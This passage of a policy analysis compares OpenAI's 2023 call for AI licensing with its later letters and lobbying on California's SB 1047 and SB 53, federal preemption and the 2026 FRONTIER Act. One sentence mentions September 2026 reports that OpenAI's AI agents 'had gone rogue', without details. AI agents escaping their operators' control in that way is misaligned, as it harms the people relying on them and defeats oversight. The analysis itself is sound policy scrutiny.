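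Cruz criticised California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September, and compared it to a state vehicle-licensing office for AI models. He then asked all four witnesses how harmful it would be to "winning the race for AI" if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

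Lima-Strong summarised this as opposition to requiring developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked only about government approval. A law can require a company to test a model or hire outside auditors without making it wait for that approval, so Altman's answer was compatible with the tests and audits he had recommended to Kennedy. It is much harder to reconcile with the licensing agency, because a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval. Altman's defenders can point to the words "heavy handed" and argue that he still favoured a lighter system, but he did not describe one.

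The comparison with Europe was also misleading. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to obtain a government licence before release. Altman's 2023 plan was closer to prior approval than the European law.

Altman said that a country needs computing infrastructure, algorithms and data to build the best AI models. He said that strict limits on training data, or obstacles to building data centres and making chips, could put the United States behind. He argued that American influence comes from making products that people around the world want to use, and that people would choose foreign products if regulation held American ones back. He was also "nervous about standards being set too early", though he thought a government body could adopt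 standards once the industry had worked them out. Most of these concerns were about regulation other than licensing, and he did not explain why requiring a licence for a handful of frontier models would do so much damage.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said that it wasn't and that some policy was good, but he worried that it could easily go too far. "As I have learned more about how the world works I am more afraid," he said. He then compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it themselves. They can do so partly because US regulators must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. In 2023, Altman had cited air travel as an example of a field where licensing was common.

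In 2023 Altman had told Welch that a badly designed agency might slow American companies and let China move ahead. He gave this risk far more weight in 2025. By then President Trump had returned to office and reversed much of his predecessor's AI policy, and Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by attacking companies that had supported regulation.

By Altman's own reasoning, progress in AI should have made licensing more urgent. He had told Hirono that the country would need licensing as AI approached AGI, and in his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term. He therefore called prior approval disastrous while expecting the systems he had wanted to license to arrive within four years. His remark to Schatz suggests that he had changed his mind about regulation, but he did not name an event or finding that had persuaded him. Of the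 explanations for OpenAI's record, the one that fits this exchange least well is that its position has been consistent.

There is no public record of OpenAI formally withdrawing the licensing proposal, and the company has kept the 2023 testimony on its website. Altman did not mention it in his answer to Cruz. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules again.

Blumenthal ended the 2023 hearing by saying that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then object to every rule it proposes. He said he sensed that in this case the willingness to take part was genuine. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's AI agents had gone rogue, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company that it appeared to be putting performance and profit ahead of public safety. He called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", which Altman had recommended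 to Kennedy three years earlier.

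## The letter against SB 1047, compared with the 2023 proposal

Fifteen months after Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI models, California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, a bill covering the same kind of model. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter from Jason Kwon to State Senator Scott Wiener dated 21 August 2024. The Assembly passed the bill a week later. The state Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Wiener's office.

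Legislators were still changing the text when Kwon wrote. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August. Kwon mentioned the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, which both had roles in the final bill. He did not mention a planned state agency that Wiener had cut on 15 August. He was therefore probably responding to the milder, amended version.

### What the bill required

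The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, a covered model had the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation, so a model that cost less than $100 million to train would stay exempt even if computing became much cheaper.

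The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from an AI model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

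Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down completely. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company that published an open model did not have to disable copies other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, a document describing how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. It had to follow the protocol and publish a copy, with information such as trade secrets redacted.

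Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. The bill also prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

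Several further duties would have let outsiders check on the developer:

- From January 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.
- It had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, that increased the risk of critical harm.
- A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.
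- It could not stop employees from reporting violations or unreasonable risks to the state, or punish them for doing so.

Operators of large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek damages or ask a court to order the developer to stop. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations and guidance written by the state's Government Operations Agency. Neither body could approve or reject a particular model, and the bill did not require a licence.

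### What the August amendments removed

The bill was considerably tougher before the amendments of 15 August. Calvin, who is now at Encode, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* while working for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The most important change removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have received developers' protocols and audit reports and issued safety guidance.

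The amendments also ended civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent threat, and dropped the threat of perjury charges over false compliance certificates. Developers would have to take reasonable care rather than give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Courts lost an explicit power to order a model's shutdown or deletion. Wiener also added some duties, including binding rules for auditors and a requirement to publish the protocols.

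In July, Anthropic had asked for a bill that focused on holding companies responsible for catastrophes and relied less on enforcement before any harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill and called the changes "more about optics than substance", because they did little for universities and open-source developers. OpenAI sent its letter six days after the amendments, which had removed the bill's dedicated regulator and much of the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred.

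### Altman's plan and the bill

The table sets Altman's 2023 proposals to the Senate against the final bill.

| Altman's 2023 proposals | SB 1047 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for models above a threshold | A developer could release a model without the state's approval. | Absent |
| Power to revoke the licence | The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the developer. | Weaker |
| A new federal agency | A state board and an existing state agency would write rules, and the Attorney General would enforce the law. | Weaker |
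| A threshold based on capabilities or, more simply, computing power | The bill used computing power and cost. | Present |
| Government safety standards based on dangerous capabilities | Developers wrote their own protocols and had to take reasonable care. State safety guidance was not binding. | Weaker |
| Specific tests that a model must pass before release | Developers chose the tests, but could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. | Weaker |
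| Independent audits of whether a model met the standards | An independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. | Present |
| Publication of test results | Developers had to keep the results and publish redacted protocols and audit reports. | Weaker |
| Exemption for small developers | Models that cost $100 million or less to train were exempt. | Present |
| "Clear responsibility" for companies when AI causes harm, with no details | The state could seek penalties and damages. | Stronger |
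| Nothing about incident reports or whistleblowers in the three-point plan | The bill required incident reports within 72 hours and protected whistleblowers. | Stronger |

The biggest difference between the plans was that the agency Altman proposed could have blocked a release beforehand. Under SB 1047, a company could have gone ahead on its own judgement, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge to intervene. OpenAI had asked Congress to take much more power over its products than California was proposing.

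A company could still prefer the licence to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. With a licence, it would know before release that it had satisfied the regulator. Under SB 1047, a court would decide after an accident whether the company had done enough, and the company could face large penalties. This would have been a coherent reason to support Altman's plan and oppose Wiener's bill, but Kwon's letter did not mention liability.

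### Kwon's arguments

Kwon argued mainly that national security is a federal responsibility. He objected that a bill covering weapons of mass destruction gave enforcement and compliance duties to the Attorney General and the Board. He said the White House, the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies had the knowledge to manage these risks, including their international side. He wrote that if states competed with them for the few qualified people, the country's expertise would be spread thinly across agencies.

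The concern about expertise was reasonable, since the Board needed specialists in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety. But the bill left federal agencies free to do everything Kwon wanted. California's guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing AI. The bill's safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract, and no part of the bill applied where federal law preempted it. If Congress had adopted Altman's licensing plan, it could have overridden SB 1047 at the same time.

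Kwon next argued that federal policies would encourage innovation, while a patchwork of state laws would hinder it. He did not name another state whose rules conflicted with California's, so he was warning about what might follow. Several state laws are much less of a burden if they match, which is the idea behind OpenAI's later reverse federalism.

Kwon also predicted that the bill would slow innovation in California and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the law would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. Wiener's answer does not address companies that withhold their models. They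 could have avoided the law that way, but they would have lost a market of nearly 40 million people, and Kwon offered no evidence that any company planned to do so.

To show that federal work was under way, Kwon listed the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills that OpenAI supported:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress.
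- The CREATE AI Act would widen access to resources for AI research.
- The NSF AI Education Act would train more people to work with AI.

None of these bills, as Kwon described them, would have required a developer to test a model, hire an auditor or hold back a dangerous release. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

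The letter departs furthest from Altman's testimony in what it asks of the federal government. Both men wanted the federal government to take charge, but Kwon asked only for "a clear set of AI policies". Although a letter to a state senator was not the obvious place to propose a federal licensing law, Kwon used it to recommend particular bills in Congress, and he could have added that OpenAI wanted Congress to impose the duties in SB 1047. His omission is hard to explain if OpenAI objected only to a state, rather than Congress, imposing those duties.

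Kwon wrote that states could address deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres and power plants. This would let states regulate some uses of AI but leave frontier models, OpenAI's main product, to Congress, which had not regulated them. He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates. Wiener countered that if California had waited for Congress, it would never have passed its data privacy law and its residents would have had no protection for their data, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

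### Did the letter criticise a single provision?

Wiener's claim that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" is not literally true. Kwon criticised the Attorney General's enforcement role and the creation of the Board, both of which were in the bill. But these objections concern who would carry out the bill. He did not object to the required audits, the shutdown capability, the 72-hour deadline, the whistleblower protections or the duty of reasonable care, and he mentioned safety protocols only to show that the bill touched on national security. Wiener was right that OpenAI had not identified any safety duty it considered unreasonable.

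Wiener also overstated what OpenAI had conceded. According to Silicon Republic, he said the company had acknowledged that the bill's core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", and he did not accept the others by leaving them unmentioned.

Other opponents argued about the bill's substance. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly two days before Kwon's letter. They said the standards and tests needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped. They thought federal controls on the physical tools needed to build weapons would do more good than limits on models, since a developer in another state could still publish a dangerous model online. They also warned that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies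 might influence the regulators to protect their power. But they supported the whistleblower protections and welcomed the new public reporting rules.

Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, but they argued that the state should defer to the federal government on AI safety. Kwon cited Lofgren's opposition to the bill and her warnings about California's economy, but left out her criticisms of AI testing.

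OpenAI may have avoided the bill's substance because it would have opposed even a perfect state bill. It may also have found the duties awkward to criticize, since Altman had recommended independent audits to Kennedy and the company already published a framework for testing its own models. The letter is consistent with both explanations, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI would have accepted SB 1047 with a few changes, because OpenAI requested none in it.

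### The former employees and Anthropic

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI over safety concerns, answered the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's opposition. They wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, had largely agreed to the same requirements in voluntary commitments made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would make companies show the public that they were keeping these promises, and hold them accountable if they were not.

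They said OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be made in good faith. They argued that the federal efforts OpenAI cited did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and that Congress could preempt the California law if it did act. They called the predicted exodus from California contrived and noted that OpenAI had also talked of leaving Europe over the AI Act, then stayed.

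The two men also gave reasons to distrust voluntary commitments. When they resigned, OpenAI had demanded that they give up the right ever to criticise the company or risk losing millions of dollars in equity. They said it had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures and fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

Saunders and Kokotajlo's point about existing commitments makes it hard to argue that SB 1047 would have forced OpenAI to work in a completely different way. But a legal duty is a greater burden than a promise, even when a company's practices stay the same, because the company can be sued for breaking it. They had worked at OpenAI, but they inferred bad faith mainly from public statements and did not describe any internal discussion of the bill. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it strongly disagreed with their "mischaracterization" of its position.

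Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a statement in favour of the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The total covers four companies and includes people who had already left, so it is weak evidence of how common this view was among OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic viewed the amended bill more favorably than OpenAI did. Silicon Republic counted Anthropic among the bill's opponents, but on the day Kwon wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the company was not certain of this. He thought the bill would push every developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, since nothing then prevented a company from misleading the public about its testing. He also thought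 the possibility of liability would give companies a reason to make their protocols work.

Amodei then objected to particular provisions. He worried that vague audit rules could distract auditors from the most important safety questions, and that the Attorney General could still go to court before any harm had occurred. He considered the incident-reporting deadline too short and the whistleblower protections open to abuse. He expected these burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law sensibly.

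Amodei agreed with Kwon that the federal government might, in theory, handle national security risks best, but he feared that Congress would not act in time. Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks to become possible in perhaps one to three years. Kwon did not say when Congress might pass binding rules or what should protect the public until then.

Anthropic would have had the same duties as OpenAI and described them as "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". This makes it unlikely that OpenAI opposed the bill because it could not afford to comply. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because legislators had already adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, so the bill suited Anthropic better than the original had. But Kwon acknowledged that OpenAI had spoken with Wiener's staff for several months, and OpenAI's letter proposed no amendments.

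### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom, who had received a copy of Kwon's letter, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would hold large models to strict standards even when they performed basic tasks.

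Newsom shared OpenAI's concern about innovation and noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he disagreed with OpenAI's central argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that any California-only approach had to be based on evidence and science.

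The veto gave OpenAI the outcome it had asked for, but Newsom's message does not show that OpenAI's letter persuaded him. He had heard from many other opponents, including Nancy Pelosi and eight other members of Congress from California. Private influence by OpenAI or anyone else cannot be ruled out either, because a veto message gives only the reasons a governor wants to make public.

Newsom's objection to thresholds would also have applied to Altman's plan. Newsom's interest in how people use AI was closer to the position IBM's Christina Montgomery took at the 2023 hearing.

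## Requests that federal law override the states

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI said it supported federal AI regulation. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to shield developers from state laws like SB 1047, and in August it asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own rules. A company might make such requests because it wants Congress to regulate AI, or because it wants to avoid binding rules altogether. The best evidence of OpenAI's motive is what it proposed in place of the state laws and which federal rules existed when it asked.

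### The March 2025 submission to the White House

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and replaced it with one that made American "global AI dominance" national policy (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The White House then invited proposals for an AI Action Plan.

Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI on 13 March. In his section on regulation he did not ask for the return of the safety-test reports that Biden's order had required. His first proposal, under the heading "Preemption", was an exchange between AI companies and the federal government. Companies would keep the government informed about the risks and capabilities of their models, and federal agencies would set up secure sites for testing. Companies that took part would receive several benefits:

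- They would be exempt from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier.
- The government would share classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese industrial espionage.
- They would find it easier to win government contracts, including national security work.
- The government would strongly protect any information they shared.

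The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and would give companies a single point of contact with the government. Lehane described participation as "purely voluntary and optional". The department would coordinate technical standards for testing and safeguarding models, but he proposed no requirement that companies follow them, no penalty for failing a test and no power to stop a dangerous release.

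Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they do not. This principle implies binding rules, but his scheme included none. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so Congress would have had to pass a law that bound the states but not the developers.

Lehane was also unclear about how many state laws he wanted to override. He presented the exchange as relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, but the exemption he requested covered only rules on frontier model security, which few of those bills addressed.

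His main argument for preemption was that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so they could burden American developers while their Chinese rivals escaped, he wrote. But a binding federal law would be just as hard to enforce in China. The argument therefore supports light regulation at every level of government, and it does little to explain why Congress should regulate instead of California.

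The proposal puzzled some people sympathetic to preemption. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, said "it confuses me a little bit", according to *Openai trump proposal regulation* (2025). The article noted that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws and did not respond to a request for comment.

In OpenAI's defence, the new administration had just abolished the main federal reporting rule, and a request for mandatory regulation would probably have failed. A voluntary scheme may have been the most the company could get. But it could have asked Congress to leave state laws in place until federal ones were ready. Instead it asked for preemption without binding federal duties, which the consistency explanation predicts it would not do.

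The White House adopted only part of the proposal. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Action Plan, published in July, recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

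By then Congress had considered a much broader form of preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Laws that applied to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have remained enforceable. The House passed the bill by one vote. Senators rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, then removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

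The moratorium imposed no safety duties on developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, later wrote that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

OpenAI does not appear to have taken a formal position on the clause. The closest it came was an exchange at the Senate hearing on 8 May, days before House Republicans released their text. Cruz asked Altman whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what such a period would mean, but that a single federal approach with a light touch sounded great to him. He supported preemption in principle but did not endorse the moratorium that Congress later wrote. Still, a company that objected only to state regulation had good reason to oppose a bill that would have left nobody regulating AI, and Anthropic's chief executive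 opposed it publicly.

### The August 2025 letter to Newsom

The Senate's vote left California free to pass SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047. The bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and would protect whistleblowers. On 11 August, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not name SB 53 but asked Governor Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements through international and federal frameworks.

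Lehane proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as CAISI. Lawyers call this a safe harbour, because a company that meets a stated condition is protected from liability under the law.

The two routes would have had very different effects. The EU code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it commit to writing a safety framework, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties resemble SB 53's, though SB 53 requires incident reports to go to California. Agreements with CAISI were voluntary and covered tests of capabilities relevant to national security. They did not have to include a published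 safety framework, incident reports to California or whistleblower protections.

A company needed only one of the two, and OpenAI had already taken steps toward both. Lehane told Newsom that OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the code, and that it had formally committed to working with CAISI. Under his proposal, OpenAI could probably have satisfied California's frontier safety law without doing anything new for California. A company would also have qualified by signing, whether or not it kept its promises. Lehane wrote of "integrating the provisions" of the code into a compliance pathway, so he may have expected California to check those provisions too, but he did not ask for that.

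He argued that duplicate rules waste effort and that federal agencies can run tests that need classified information, which a state "simply cannot do". He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that critics blame for making housing harder to build. He also asked the state to exempt start-ups. The point about testing was sound but did not count against SB 53, which left testing to the developers.

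Lehane's recommendation of an EU code as a substitute for a state law was also awkward, because five months earlier, in March, he had complained that some state bills followed the EU's approach to AI and could burden American companies. He could reply that OpenAI had to deal with the European rules anyway, so it would avoid a second set if California accepted them.

#### Was the letter opposition?

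Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped draft SB 53, called the letter an attempt to "gut" the bill by removing all its requirements for companies that worked with the federal government on evaluations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, called the letter "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the easiest available rules.

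Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. According to The Decoder, he said the company had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards".

Kwon was right that Lehane did not ask Newsom to veto a bill or legislators to reject one, as OpenAI had done with SB 1047. Kwon's description also fits the European route reasonably well, since two similar sets of duties can be harmonised by counting compliance with one as compliance with both. It does not fit the federal route, because there were no comparable federal duties. If California had adopted that route, a developer could have replaced a legal obligation to the public with a voluntary agreement about testing. Calvin's word "gut" therefore fairly describes what the federal route would have done, whatever OpenAI intended.

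In a public summary the next day, OpenAI (2025) described the choice as one between "clear national standards" and a patchwork, and said it had consistently argued for "consistent federal guidelines". But companies can ignore guidelines, and no federal law then required developers to follow a safety standard for frontier models. In 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for much more than guidelines.

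Legislators later adopted a much narrower version of the idea. Under SB 53 as Newsom signed it, the state can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The other duties still apply, so companies avoid duplicate paperwork without escaping the substance of the law. Lehane could have requested this kind of harmonisation, which his critics would have found hard to fault.

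### The December 2025 order and the White House framework

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but dropped the attempt after opposition from both parties. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December that set up the task force to sue states. In it, he told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The order itself placed no safety duties on developers.

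That proposal, which the White House published in March 2026, asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, Biometric Update reported. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and could decide how their own police and schools used AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 regulate development, so they would have been among the first laws overridden.

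OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on either the order or the framework. Both were closer to Lehane's March 2025 request than to Altman's 2023 plan, because they restricted the states without requiring developers to pass any safety test.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

OpenAI's request had changed by the summer of 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that on 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law based partly on existing and pending state laws, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

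The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, or longer if Congress extended the ban. Roll Call reported that it would not affect state laws on the use and deployment of AI. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks that identify AI-generated content. The document also said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft did not distinguish "federalized" laws from preempted ones.

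Unlike the moratorium, this draft also imposed federal duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish frameworks explaining how they assessed catastrophic risks, protected their models from theft and responded to safety incidents. They could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the work of Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. He wanted frontier developers to face clear requirements on audits, incident reports, security and whistleblower protection, and he wanted CAISI to lead the testing of the most advanced models. He also wanted a "single national frontier safety regime", but did not say whether three years was the right length for preemption.

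On 23 July, the two sponsors introduced a revised and more focused bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such models that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. For the largest developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, organisations licensed by the Commerce Department must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. These organisations would be immune from most lawsuits over the models they assess, which might encourage qualified experts to take on the work but would also weaken their incentive to be careful.

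The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. A company that violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The bill would thus give the government a power to stop a model, which OpenAI's March 2025 proposal lacked. Unlike the licence Altman proposed in 2023, it would not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

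In return, states could not impose new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. PRIA's *HR9925* says that in those areas states could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The restriction is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered any law specifically about developing a model. State attorneys general could also bring some cases under the federal act.

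In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the June draft, welcomed the revision but called for more changes. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it supports the bill as introduced. Lehane's favourable comments came eight days earlier and concerned the first draft.

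### The Senate talks and the position in December 2026

Cruz, Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Their draft would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court, according to the Reuters report that Stan summarised in September. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. They had not published a text.

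OpenAI lobbied for legislation while these talks were under way. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the company emailed congressional offices on 9 September, the day Lehane publicly called for mandatory requirements, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". The email is modest evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI supports regulation only in public. It does not show which terms the company sought in private, and OpenAI is not known to have publicly endorsed the senators' draft.

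Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns that week (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said a committee vote could come only in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

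The House bill had not moved much further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action as of September. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor a general preemption of state AI laws. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

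In 2025, OpenAI wanted voluntary federal arrangements and relief from binding state law. By mid-2026, it still preferred federal rules to state ones, but it wanted them to include mandatory audits, incident reports and security standards. This fits a change in OpenAI's position better than the claim that it always wanted the same thing. Advocates who suspect lip service can still point out that OpenAI has not yet been subject to the kind of federal law it now requests.

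### The case for a single national standard

A frontier model that fails in one state could harm people in all the others. Congress represents everyone the models affect, but if California in practice sets the rules for the whole country, people in other states cannot vote for the legislators who write those rules.

The federal government also has the national security expertise that Kwon stressed in 2024. Lehane argued in July 2026 that states should not have to make national security decisions for the country. A federal law could make it easier for the United States to negotiate international rules, since a foreign government cannot easily reach an agreement with 50 state legislatures.

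Supporters of preemption often emphasise the cost of complying with many different laws. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". The cost is real for a small company that must follow dozens of state rules on hiring, privacy and chatbots, but it is a weaker reason to preempt frontier safety laws, which apply mainly to companies that spend enormous sums on training and can afford lawyers.

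A better argument is that a federal law could protect the public more than the state laws it replaced. CSIS suggested that the states' experiments could serve as a blueprint for Congress. If Congress copied the duties in the state laws and added a power to halt a dangerous model, as the FRONTIER Act would, the public might gain more from that new power than it lost from the states giving up theirs. The argument depends on the strength of the federal law, so it supports the 2026 bills much better than it supports the moratorium or OpenAI's March 2025 proposal.

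### The case against preemption

States have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has not. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state regulation "into a federal ceiling". States would then have to wait for Congress to act on any new danger, and Congress took from 2023 to 2026 just to produce serious drafts. Even a good federal law might soon be out of date because the field changes so quickly.

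Preemption also leaves enforcement more dependent on whoever holds power in Washington. An administration that disliked AI regulation could appoint a Secretary of Commerce who never used the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act. Letting state attorneys general enforce federal standards reduces this risk, but it would not let them add duties that Congress left out.

In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, ARI (2026), Encode and other groups asked for a federal floor that states could exceed. They wanted the government to set mandatory standards and require independent audits, and warned Congress not to trade "strong state laws" for "weaker federal standards". Their position was compatible with nearly every duty Lehane had endorsed that July, and they disagreed with him mainly about whether states could go further.

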